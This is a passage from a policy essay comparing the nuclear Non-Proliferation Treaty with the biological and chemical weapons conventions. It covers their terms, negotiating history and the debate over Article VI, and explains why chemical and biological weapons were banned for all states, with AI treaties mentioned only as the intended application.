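# Unequal and equal weapons treaties: the NPT, the chemical and biological bans, and the lessons for AI agreements

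## What do the three treaties require, and of whom?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are the main multilateral treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Governments concluded the NPT in 1968, the BWC in 1972 and the CWC in 1993, and almost every state now belongs to all three. The NPT divides its parties into two groups. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them, while all the others promise never to acquire any. The BWC prohibits all its parties from having biological weapons, and the CWC does the same for chemical weapons.

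A two-tier treaty allows one group of parties what it forbids to the rest, while a total ban forbids all parties to develop, produce, hold or transfer a weapon. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, the American physicist Panofsky (1998) found the combination of the two contradictory, because nuclear weapons, by far the most destructive of the three, remained legitimate within limits while international law had outlawed chemical and biological weapons, which were of "more limited and problematic effectiveness". Governments that wanted to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty would have to choose between these two designs or mix them.

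### The NPT, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles. A paragraph about ratification in Article IX separates the tiers by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The article names no country, but only five fit the description: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), the United Kingdom, France and China.

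Since the criterion is a date in the past, no further state can meet it. A country that built weapons later may join only without them, as South Africa did in 1991 after dismantling its own. Four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The date is also hard to change. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate in Vienna. Each of the five can therefore veto any change to the clause that gives it its status.

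The core prohibitions are in Article I, which binds nuclear-weapon states, and Article II, which binds non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. A non-nuclear-weapon state may not receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them. Article I bans help only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so one nuclear-weapon state may help another with warhead design, as the United States has helped the United Kingdom since 1958.

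These articles do not forbid the five from possessing nuclear weapons, but they do not grant them a right to do so either. Governments still argue over this distinction. The parties normally hold a review conference every five years to assess the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. An early draft of the 2026 conference's document included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. By the fourth version, the drafters had removed or weakened this principle and other passages, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

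Article III of the NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states, though all five have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection. Safeguards must cover all "source or special fissionable material" (broadly, uranium and thorium in the first case, plutonium and enriched uranium in the second) in all the non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful nuclear activities, including any that it controls abroad. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins today must open talks with the agency by the day it deposits its ratification, and must have an agreement in force within eighteen months. The article also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon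 state unless safeguards will apply, but it sets no such condition on supplies to the five nuclear-weapon states.

Article IV, by contrast, sets the same terms for all parties. It preserves their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided that they comply with Articles I and II. Parties that can help others to do so must cooperate, with particular regard to the developing areas of the world. Article V now looks outdated, because it reflects the hope of some engineers in the 1960s that nuclear explosions could be used to dig canals and harbours. Since Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states any nuclear explosive, even a peaceful one, Article V promised them the benefits of such explosions at a price that excluded the cost of research, but no such service was ever set up.

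Article VI, the disarmament clause, obliges "each of the Parties", including the non-nuclear-weapon states, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on three subjects: an early end to the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. Diplomats tend to paraphrase this as a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states, as does the United Nations summary of the 2026 conference, but the text is both broader and weaker than that. It contains no deadline, no number of warheads and no provision for inspectors. The preamble also links the elimination of nuclear arsenals to the treaty on general and complete disarmament, the most distant of the three goals. In practice the duty falls mainly on the five, because a country with no warheads has little to offer in such negotiations. But without a date or quantity to measure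 against, it is hard to establish that any of the five has breached it.

Article X of the NPT lets any party, of either tier, withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the United Nations Security Council, and state what the events are. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, with a first term of 25 years. The parties were then to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That decision was a scheduled occasion on which the lower-tier states could have refused to make the treaty permanent. Their only scheduled occasions since then have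 been the review conferences, which can neither end nor amend the treaty.

### The biological and chemical conventions

Article I of the BWC and Article I of the CWC both begin "Each State Party to this Convention undertakes never". Neither convention sets a cut-off date or permits any class of states to possess the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had run large chemical and biological weapons programmes, took on the same prohibition as countries that had never had such weapons.

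The BWC prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, or otherwise acquiring or retaining biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with the means of delivering them. A laboratory may keep a small culture of anthrax to develop a vaccine, but it could not justify a tank of it that way. Article I does not mention use in war because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited that, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes the later treaty as a supplement to the protocol. Article II requires each party to destroy its weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the convention's entry into force. Article III forbids helping anyone acquire such weapons, with no exception for help between powerful states.

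The BWC shares some features that people associate with the NPT's two tiers. Article X promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, the same phrase used in Article IV of the NPT. Equal treaties can therefore promise civilian technology too, and the NPT's promise does not by itself show that it was offered in return for accepting inequality. Like the NPT, the BWC permits withdrawal on the ground of extraordinary events. Its amendment rule, however, gives no state a privileged vote. An amendment takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of the parties has accepted it.

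The BWC has no means of checking compliance. It has no inspectorate, and its parties need not admit one another's officials to their laboratories. Negotiators began work in the 1990s on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks halted in 2001. In August 2026, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that the convention still had neither formal verification nor an institution to run it, and that a working group was drafting recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Membership has kept growing. Comoros and Kiribati became the 188th and 189th parties in 2025, according to EEAS's *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service.

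The CWC is much more elaborate than the biological ban. It forbids parties to use, develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer chemical weapons. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* also requires parties to destroy any stocks, any factories that produced them (though some may be converted) and any chemical weapons they abandoned on another party's territory. The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, inspects storage and destruction sites, and separate rules cover civilian industry that handles listed chemicals. Every party, large or small, has the same legal right to request a surprise "challenge inspection" if it doubts another's compliance, and the other party has no right to refuse.

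The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a timetable for destroying existing stocks, whereas Article VI of the NPT sets none for disarmament. OPCW's *Article IV* required a possessor to begin destruction within two years of the convention's entry into force and finish within ten, by April 2007. OPCW's *A. Declarations*, the part of the convention's Verification Annex that governs destruction, adds intermediate deadlines for Category 1, the class that includes nerve agents and mustard gas. A possessor had to destroy at least 1 per cent of that stock within three years, 20 per cent within five and 45 per cent within seven. The annex bans dumping the weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. A party that could not meet the final deadline could ask the others for an extension, but only up to fifteen years after entry into force, or April 2012. The United States and Russia, the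 two largest possessors, also missed the extended deadline.

| | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may possess the weapons | The five nuclear-weapon states | No party | No party |
| Who must accept inspection | Non-nuclear-weapon states, for all peaceful nuclear material | No party | Every party, for stocks, destruction sites and relevant industry, and on challenge |
| Who must disarm, and by when | All parties must negotiate on disarmament; no date | Any party with stocks, within nine months of entry into force | Any party with stocks, by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension |
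| In force since | 5 March 1970 | 26 March 1975 | 29 April 1997 |
| Parties | 191 | 189 | 193 |

The NPT figure includes North Korea, because the other parties have never settled whether its withdrawal took legal effect.

### Equal rules, equal starting positions, equal effects

People who call the NPT unequal and the two conventions equal are usually referring to the rules. Rules are equal when every party has the same duties and rights. Starting positions are equal when the parties have comparable capabilities when the rules begin to apply. Effects are equal when compliance burdens all parties about equally and protects them about equally well. A treaty can be equal in any one of these ways without being equal in the other two.

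The CWC set the same rules for every party, but the parties started with very different stockpiles. By Panofsky's figures, the United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agent in 1998 and Russia about 40,000, and destroying it all would cost as much as $15 billion to $20 billion. Most parties held none and so had nothing to destroy. The convention requires each possessor to pay for destroying its own weapons and, as a rule, for the inspectors who monitor the work.

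The negotiators addressed this. The annex that the OPCW publishes bases the order of destruction on a principle of "levelling out" and takes account of each party's interest in "undiminished security" during the destruction period. Much of the levelling comes from requiring every party to destroy the same minimum percentage of its stockpile by each deadline. If all the American and Russian agent had fallen in Category 1, and both countries had kept exactly to the minimum timetable, the gap of 10,000 tons between them would have shrunk to 5,500 after seven years and to nothing after ten. The NPT's cut-off date, by contrast, turns the difference that existed at the end of 1966 into a legal status.

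Equal rules can have unequal effects even after the stocks are gone. Panofsky pointed out that the United States, having renounced chemical and biological weapons, could no longer threaten to answer an attack in kind and had to rely on its conventional superiority or on a nuclear threat. A state with a weak army and no nuclear weapons makes the same promise but has neither option. The total ban may therefore reduce its security more than it reduces a great power's.

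The NPT also affects some non-nuclear-weapon states more than others, even though they all have the same obligations. Safeguards are a heavy burden for Japan, which has a large nuclear industry, but hardly affect a country without a reactor. The right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV is worth more to a government that can afford a power station. Unequal rules and unequal effects call for different remedies. A government that objects to the rules will want the five nuclear-weapon states to accept the duties it has accepted, whereas one that objects to the effects may settle for money, technology or a promise of protection, without any change to the rules.

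## Why does the NPT recognise five nuclear-weapon states, and what was promised in return?

The NPT has two tiers because its drafters wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons before anyone had agreed on how to abolish them. By the time the text was ready, five states had tested them. Most other states accepted the division on the understanding that it was temporary. That never became a condition of the treaty, and the parties still dispute what the five promised.

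### From the Irish resolution to a demand for balance

The idea for the NPT came from Ireland. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, told the United Nations General Assembly that the danger from nuclear weapons would rise much faster than the number of states owning them. He argued that the existing owners had much to lose in a nuclear war, whereas a small state or a revolutionary group might see a brief advantage in using a bomb. Talks on general disarmament were going slowly, and Aiken thought that new nuclear powers would wreck them.

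*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who attended the later negotiations, describes the first objections to the plan. Argentina's delegate complained that it would legally sanction an unequal situation. The French delegate said that France, which had not yet tested a bomb, would not accept exclusion from the nuclear powers while they kept adding to their stockpiles. France tested its first device in February 1960 and so was later recognised as a nuclear-weapon state. Aiken answered that a state that gave up the weapons to get others to do the same would probably serve its own interests better than one that added to the danger.

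Aiken also said that the Irish draft of 1960 left existing arsenals alone because the nuclear powers depended on them for defence and no method of inspection could reliably find a hidden stockpile, which an unscrupulous state might use to dominate the world. The nuclear powers could therefore keep their weapons "pending future agreement". The United States abstained. Its delegate argued that the nuclear powers could not expect others to forgo the weapons indefinitely while refusing to halt their own build-up. Shaker suspects that the United States was mainly protecting its plans to share weapons with allies, and notes that the United States had dropped this argument by the time India and others used it against the NPT.

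On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a revised Irish resolution. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not give other states control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and those other states would not make or acquire nuclear weapons. Articles I and II of the NPT follow this outline. The United States could vote in favour because the word "control" let it keep stationing weapons in allied countries as long as Americans kept charge of them.

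*Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) recounts that before serious drafting could begin, the United States and the Soviet Union had to settle a dispute over an American plan for a nuclear force that NATO members would own jointly. The Soviet Union thought the plan could give West Germany a way to get the bomb. The two governments took until late 1966 to finish a deal that ended the plan and left NATO's existing nuclear arrangements in place.

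The states without nuclear weapons used the delay to set terms. The main forum was the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, with five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned states: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France never took its seat because President de Gaulle considered the committee a propaganda exercise, according to a U.S. State Department history. The eight non-aligned states sponsored resolution 2028, which the U.N. General Assembly (1965) adopted on 19 November by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. It set out five principles for the treaty. One required "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and another required the treaty to be a step towards general disarmament and especially nuclear disarmament. The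 other three covered loopholes, workable provisions and the right to set up regional nuclear-free zones. The resolution did not define an acceptable balance, and the delegates in Geneva argued about it for the next two years.

The cut-off date of 1 January 1967 fits this history. China had tested in October 1964, so it qualified, as did France, although neither helped to draft the treaty or joined it until 1992. A much earlier date would have required one or both to disarm before joining, while a future date would have given other governments a reason to test quickly. The five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, but the drafters cannot simply have copied that list, because in 1968 the government in Taiwan still held China's seat.

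### How the disarmament article got into the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate drafts in 1965 and identical drafts on 24 August 1967, all of which mentioned disarmament only in their preambles. Both governments wanted a treaty on non-proliferation alone. They said that if the treaty had to wait for other measures, it would stall over the same disputes, chiefly about priorities and verification, that had blocked those measures.

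India and Sweden had argued since 1965 for a package tying non-proliferation to a nuclear test ban, an end to the production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) and other steps. In May 1967 India went further and suggested that no country should manufacture nuclear weapons from then on. This would have left existing stocks unequal but put every state under the same rule for the future, and the superpowers would not consider it.

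Mexico found the formula that the nuclear powers could accept. According to the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967), Mexican ambassador Jorge Castañeda agreed with them on 19 September that insisting on specific disarmament measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. The nuclear powers could not promise to reach agreements with one another, he said, but they could promise to negotiate in good faith. He called this an "imperfect obligation" because no sanction would back it, but still thought it worth more than a statement of intent in the preamble. He also asked for a legal duty to share civilian nuclear technology, arguing that if the non-nuclear powers gave up certain experiments for all time, it was only fair that they receive the scientific benefits in return.

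*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) reproduces the American telegrams and memoranda on what happened next. The American negotiator, Adrian Fisher, would have preferred stronger words in the preamble to a separate article. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, saw no harm in an article, since "we will be negotiating here for many years". Both men wanted other countries' votes. A State Department planner had warned in April 1967 that those countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, described the Mexican amendments as the fallback Washington had been preparing for.

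The two delegations then weakened the text. The Americans objected to Mexico's phrase "with all speed and perseverance" because other parties might use it at a review conference to accuse the nuclear powers of failing in their obligations. They also resisted any commitment to nuclear disarmament that was separate from a general reduction of armed forces. The Soviets refused to mention verification because they thought it would arouse suspicion among the states the article was meant to win over. The two sides settled on "effective measures". Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained in February 1968 that the obligations had become considerably weaker, and she got the text partly strengthened again.

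| | Mexican proposal, September 1967 | US-Soviet draft, January 1968 | Final Article VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | Each nuclear-weapon state | Each party | Each party |
| How fast | "With all speed and perseverance" | Nothing stated | An end to the arms race "at an early date" |
| On what | A test ban, an end to manufacture, the liquidation of stockpiles, the removal of weapons and delivery systems from arsenals, and general disarmament | An end to the nuclear arms race, disarmament, and a treaty on general disarmament | An end to the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general disarmament |

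The non-nuclear states also won regular review conferences. In talking points prepared for West German visitors, which Harries quotes, British officials frankly called the review a very great concession because it would let others "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear" powers. Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried to make lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but the drafters refused.

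The General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968, after some final changes. García Robles (1968) told his government in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* that the superpowers had accepted some of the Latin American proposals, though Argentina and Brazil still objected to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. On 1 July, the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that Washington and Moscow would soon begin talks on limiting strategic weapons.

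### Why West Germany, Italy and Sweden accepted the lower tier

Some of the loudest complaints about inequality came from America's allies. Franz Josef Strauss, a powerful figure on the right of the West German coalition, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Italian officials objected to "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. In March 1967 President Johnson's national security adviser told the Soviet ambassador that it was not easy to create a political climate in which nations appeared to accept third-class nuclear status.

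The first American and Soviet drafts would have bound these countries indefinitely. Chancellor Kiesinger said he could not accept that on behalf of younger Germans. The Italian ambassador, Roberto Caracciolo, compared a permanent treaty to an iron corset and asked for a steel one, which would bend. The result was an initial term of 25 years. According to Harries, this eased the pressure by making the sacrifice look at least partly conditional. A government in Bonn or Rome could tell its parliament that it was giving up the bomb for a generation, after which the parties would reconsider the treaty.

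West Germany and Italy had firmer reasons to sign, however. American nuclear weapons already protected them, and the deal of 1966 had left NATO's arrangements alone. West Germany had also promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so the NPT took away less than Strauss implied. Both countries had growing nuclear industries and cared a great deal about Article IV and the terms of inspection. A separate understanding gave a role to Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, which already inspected their plants. Even so, both hesitated and did not ratify until May 1975. In October 1967, a West German diplomat told an American official that Bonn would receive Mexico's disarmament article well, but Burr adds that winning West Germany's signature would take far more than Article VI.

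Japan acted similarly. Its foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told Foster that the treaty should lead to disarmament and that other countries would be hard to persuade without such a commitment. At the same time, Japan was negotiating with Washington over the terms on which American nuclear forces would defend it. Harries does not see this as hypocrisy, because governments needed a hope of equality to justify the treaty at home and protection while they remained unequal.

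Sweden is the more telling case because it was neutral and had no ally's weapons to protect it. It had studied building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s. Myrdal fought for the package of disarmament measures for years, then told the committee in February 1968 that it would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" to promise to reach agreements. Sweden signed that August. Like most states, it had concluded that having more neighbours build bombs would be worse than granting five great powers a privilege. India reached the opposite conclusion and did not join.

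### Was disarmament the price?

Many governments regard the NPT as a disarmament bargain in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament. The American law professor Daniel Joyner goes further in a book that the Arms Control Association reviewed critically, describing the treaty as a contract with three equal purposes. He stresses that the superpowers added Articles IV and VI only once they had to bring in other states.

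The strongest legal support for this reading comes from the International Court of Justice. In 1994 the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court replied in a non-binding advisory opinion on 8 July 1996. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote carried a finding that such threat or use would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. The Court could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. It added unanimously that states have an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. In the Court's view, Article VI requires states both to negotiate and to achieve disarmament by doing so.

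Christopher Ford, a lawyer who held senior non-proliferation posts under George W. Bush and Donald Trump, argued in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) that the Court's comments have no sound legal basis and offer no coherent measure of whether a state is complying. He reads Article VI literally, as requiring every party to pursue negotiations in good faith. In the Hudson Institute's *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far*, he wrote that governments in the 1960s regarded non-proliferation as the overriding goal and thought it served all of them, perhaps the non-nuclear states most. He also says American diplomats invented the slogan of "three pillars" in the 1980s to get delegates to talk about something other than disarmament.

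Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose can entitle other parties to suspend it. If states accepted non-proliferation in exchange for disarmament, a state that concludes the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side has at least the beginnings of a legal case for suspending its own duties. But if non-proliferation is worth having for its own sake, that state can object to the lack of disarmament without being justified in suspending those duties.

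Ford's reading of what Article VI legally requires is the stronger one. "To pursue negotiations" does not ordinarily mean to complete them. Mexico proposed negotiating "to arrive at" agreements, but the drafters dropped those words. Shaker quotes an American negotiator telling Congress that nobody could predict how such talks would end, so the article did not oblige the United States to achieve any agreement. That might be self-serving, but Castañeda and Myrdal, who spoke for the other side, said much the same. Romania wanted the article to bind the nuclear powers to adopt "specific measures" and did not get it. The Court's opinion contains very little of this history. Its unanimity gives it some weight, though the Assembly had not asked about disarmament and the judges gave the subject only a few paragraphs. The Marshall Islands later sued the nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate,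 but in 2016 the Court dismissed the three cases it had taken up because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they began. It has therefore never ruled on the article in a binding judgment.

Ford is less convincing about the politics. In the New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, he says that by 1965 at the latest the negotiators understood that the treaty would contain no specific disarmament requirements. The superpowers may have understood this, but India, Sweden and Romania plainly did not, since they were still asking for such requirements in 1967 and, in Romania's case, in March 1968. It is also not quite enough to say that Article VI binds everybody equally, because Shaker records that both superpowers admitted during the negotiations that the main responsibility was theirs. The nuclear-weapon states did not cite the words "each of the Parties" to argue that all parties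 shared this responsibility until the 1975 review conference.

*Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers*, a compendium of British records, gives Ford some support, because it shows officials in London worrying far more about NATO and inspections than about Articles IV and VI. But Britain was keeping its nuclear weapons, so its officials' priorities are poor evidence of what other states wanted. Britain's own minister, Fred Mulley, told the committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last". When the United Nations General Assembly commended the treaty in 1968, it also stated that effective measures on the arms race and nuclear disarmament must follow as soon as possible.

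So there was a bargain, but disarmament was not a condition of it. The five offered to negotiate because they needed signatures, and other governments used the offer to justify signing. Those governments knew they could not enforce the offer, and most would have wanted a non-proliferation treaty without it. Even on Ford's reading, though, a government that refused to negotiate, or negotiated only for show, would break the promise of good faith. In March 1968 Foster told President Johnson's National Security Council that a proposal to keep nuclear weapons off the ocean floor could "take some pressure off" over the test ban, on which talks had stalled. The treaty's text leaves open how many such substitutes good faith allows.

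### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

When the treaty's 25-year term ended in 1995, the non-nuclear states had their one chance to ask for more. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that four of the five nuclear-weapon states, their European allies and many non-aligned countries wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. About 25 non-aligned states preferred a shorter or renewable extension, such as rolling 25-year terms, which would have preserved some leverage, but they never united behind one proposal. A simple majority could have decided the extension, but a contested vote would have left a permanent treaty with many unwilling members. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, therefore put together a package that the parties could adopt without a vote.

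One part of the package added preparatory meetings to strengthen the review process. The "Principles and Objectives" called for a comprehensive test ban treaty by the end of 1996, early talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal. A resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction secured the consent of the Arab states. The Security Council had already offered new security assurances that April.

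The extension was legally binding and permanent, while the disarmament commitments given in exchange were political. A draft decision that the United Nations (1995) circulated at the conference would have recorded a conviction that extension should lead to further progress in nuclear disarmament. The decision the parties adopted "emphasised" the accompanying documents but did not make extension depend on them. Harries thinks indefinite extension made every party safer, because no state now has to fear that its neighbours' promises will expire. It also turned what he calls an uneasy political compromise into a permanent regime.

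Five years later, the non-nuclear states obtained the clearest disarmament pledge they have ever had. The final document of the 2000 review conference set out thirteen "practical steps" for carrying out Article VI. In the best known, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. The drafters of 1968 had avoided both singling out these five states and specifying a result. Other steps were more concrete: bringing the test ban into force, concluding a fissile material treaty within five years, preserving the treaty limiting missile defences, cutting short-range weapons, making reductions irreversible and reporting regularly on progress. None of this amended the NPT. Lawyers can use the document to help interpret Article VI, but a government that ignores it has not necessarily broken the treaty.

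The 2010 conference adopted a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament. The five reaffirmed their undertaking of 2000. Under Action 5, they agreed to speed up progress on reducing all types of nuclear weapon, the role of these weapons in their military doctrines and the risk of accidental use. They also agreed to report back in 2014, but the plan set no deadline for disarmament.

Non-nuclear states still treat all these texts as commitments. In March 2026 the twelve states of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, including Japan, Germany, Mexico and Nigeria, declared in *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) that the commitments remain valid and that progress on disarmament has been inadequate. The conference that spring came close to reaffirming them, but consensus failed, apparently over American demands for references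 to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The draft no longer called on the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament urgently, and instead called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control discussions.

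## Why were chemical and biological weapons banned for everyone but not nuclear weapons?

The Geneva committee that negotiated the NPT turned to biological weapons within weeks of finishing it. On 6 August 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister who had warned that the NPT would not last without some disarmament, spoke to the committee about microbiological warfare. Britain submitted a short working paper on the subject the same day, according to the archive list in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. Britain wanted a ban with no exception for the great powers. Although the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had just reserved nuclear weapons for themselves, France and China, all three signed the BWC in 1972. The United States, Russia and Britain signed the CWC in 1993.

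The usual explanation is that chemical and biological weapons had little military utility, meaning that they added little to what armed forces could achieve or deter with the available substitutes. More precisely, the claim is that a great power accepts a total ban on a weapon only when the weapon adds little to what that power already has. Low utility does not guarantee a ban, and it can differ between states. Gas that adds nothing to the American air force may be very useful to a government with a poor army and few modern bombs.

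### What makes a weapon useful

Whether a weapon is banned for everyone depends mainly on how well a commander can predict its effects, how cheaply an enemy can protect against them, whether another weapon would serve as well, and whether owning it deters attack.

Military planners can calculate quite accurately what a nuclear weapon will do, even to a target built to withstand attack. Panofsky contrasted this with chemical weapons, whose effect depends on defences the attacker cannot judge in advance, and with biological weapons, which depend on the weather and take days to work. He thought nobody could predict the result of a large biological attack on troops. He also considered chemical weapons so much less lethal than nuclear weapons, weight for weight, that he objected to calling them weapons of mass destruction.

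Masks and protective clothing work quite well against chemical and biological attack, although soldiers dislike them because they make it harder to fight. Vaccines help only if the defenders know which agent to expect. There is no comparable defence against nuclear weapons, and Panofsky used the Second World War to explain why. British defences shot down about one attacking German aircraft in ten, so a force that flew ten raids shrank to about a third (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). London suffered badly but survived. If the bombers had carried large nuclear weapons, a single one that got through would have destroyed most of the city.

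In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, an essay on his blog ACOUP, the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that modern armies abandoned gas mainly because they had better substitutes. The same quantity of high explosive does more damage and is cheaper and easier to store. Gas is also easier to protect against. A mask with filters costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, together less than the soldier's rifle, whereas only heavy armour stops explosives. Gas also hinders the army that uses it, because modern forces try to move faster than an enemy can organise a defence, and contaminated ground slows them down. If explosives are not enough, a great power can escalate to nuclear weapons, for which there is no substitute of similar power.

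Chemical weapons can at most deter a chemical attack, by threatening a reply in kind. Biological weapons are poor even at deterring a biological attack, since the victim may not know for days that it has been attacked. A nuclear arsenal threatens destruction that no defence can prevent, but how much it deters is still in dispute. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, note that statistical studies of nuclear weapons and conflict have given mixed results, and find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are more likely to fight each other indirectly. The effect of a threat can be hard to judge even in a single crisis. Panofsky recalled that before the Gulf War of 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, threatened Iraq with "all possible means" if it used chemical or biological weapons or burned Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq burned the oil fields but did not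 use the weapons. The thesis, however, requires only that governments believe in deterrence, and the nine that have nuclear weapons evidently do.

### The American decision of 1969

The best evidence of what a great power thought of these weapons before giving any up comes from the Nixon administration. Public anger had forced it to address the subject. Susan Wright, in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (1990), lists among the causes the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, a major nerve gas accident at an army test site in Utah, and a 1967 petition to President Johnson from thousands of scientists. In 1969 a Senate committee voted to eliminate the entire $16 million budget for offensive research. The administration began a review in May of that year.

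National Security Council staff summarised the departments' conclusions for a meeting on 30 October. Lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were unreliable and hard to control, and they would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. They were little better for retaliation, because it would take too long to detect an attack, reply to it and wait for the enemy population to fall ill. No agency, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep a full biological capability. The staff could see incapacitating agents bringing a significant advantage only if they were used first against an unprepared "third world" enemy that could not escalate the war.

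The departments were more divided about nerve gas. Its defenders wanted it mainly for retaliation, because a gas counterattack would force Soviet troops to fight in the same masks and heavy clothing as the Americans. The staff pointed out that this assumed a war in Europe with gas but without nuclear weapons, and that nobody had properly examined how likely such a war was. Opponents said nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack, and that the nuclear threat might even be more credible if the United States had no gas of its own.

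On 25 November 1969, Nixon gave up biological weapons completely but promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first (Nixon, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). The United States kept its chemical stockpile for retaliation. Nixon explained the biological decision by the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Yet his strongest moral language, about weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", came in the passage on chemical weapons. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), told officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two programmes separately.

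Nixon's promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, as Wright notes. American troops in Vietnam were using tear gas together with lethal weapons, and the council's staff wrote that this made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. In December 1969 the United Nations General Assembly affirmed the view of most states that the Geneva Protocol prohibited both tear gas and herbicides, with only the United States, Australia and Portugal voting against. The administration was therefore willing to accept international condemnation to keep chemicals that its army found useful.

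Wright cautions that Nixon's precise reasons remain obscure, and the staff paper shows only the advice he received. But his actions support the military explanation. The United States gave up its biological weapons before any treaty required it to and without a matching promise from the Soviet Union, which governments rarely do with weapons they value. Public protest explains why the administration held a review, but the protests had targeted both chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon gave up only the biological ones, which his advisers considered nearly worthless.

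### Why Britain separated the two weapons

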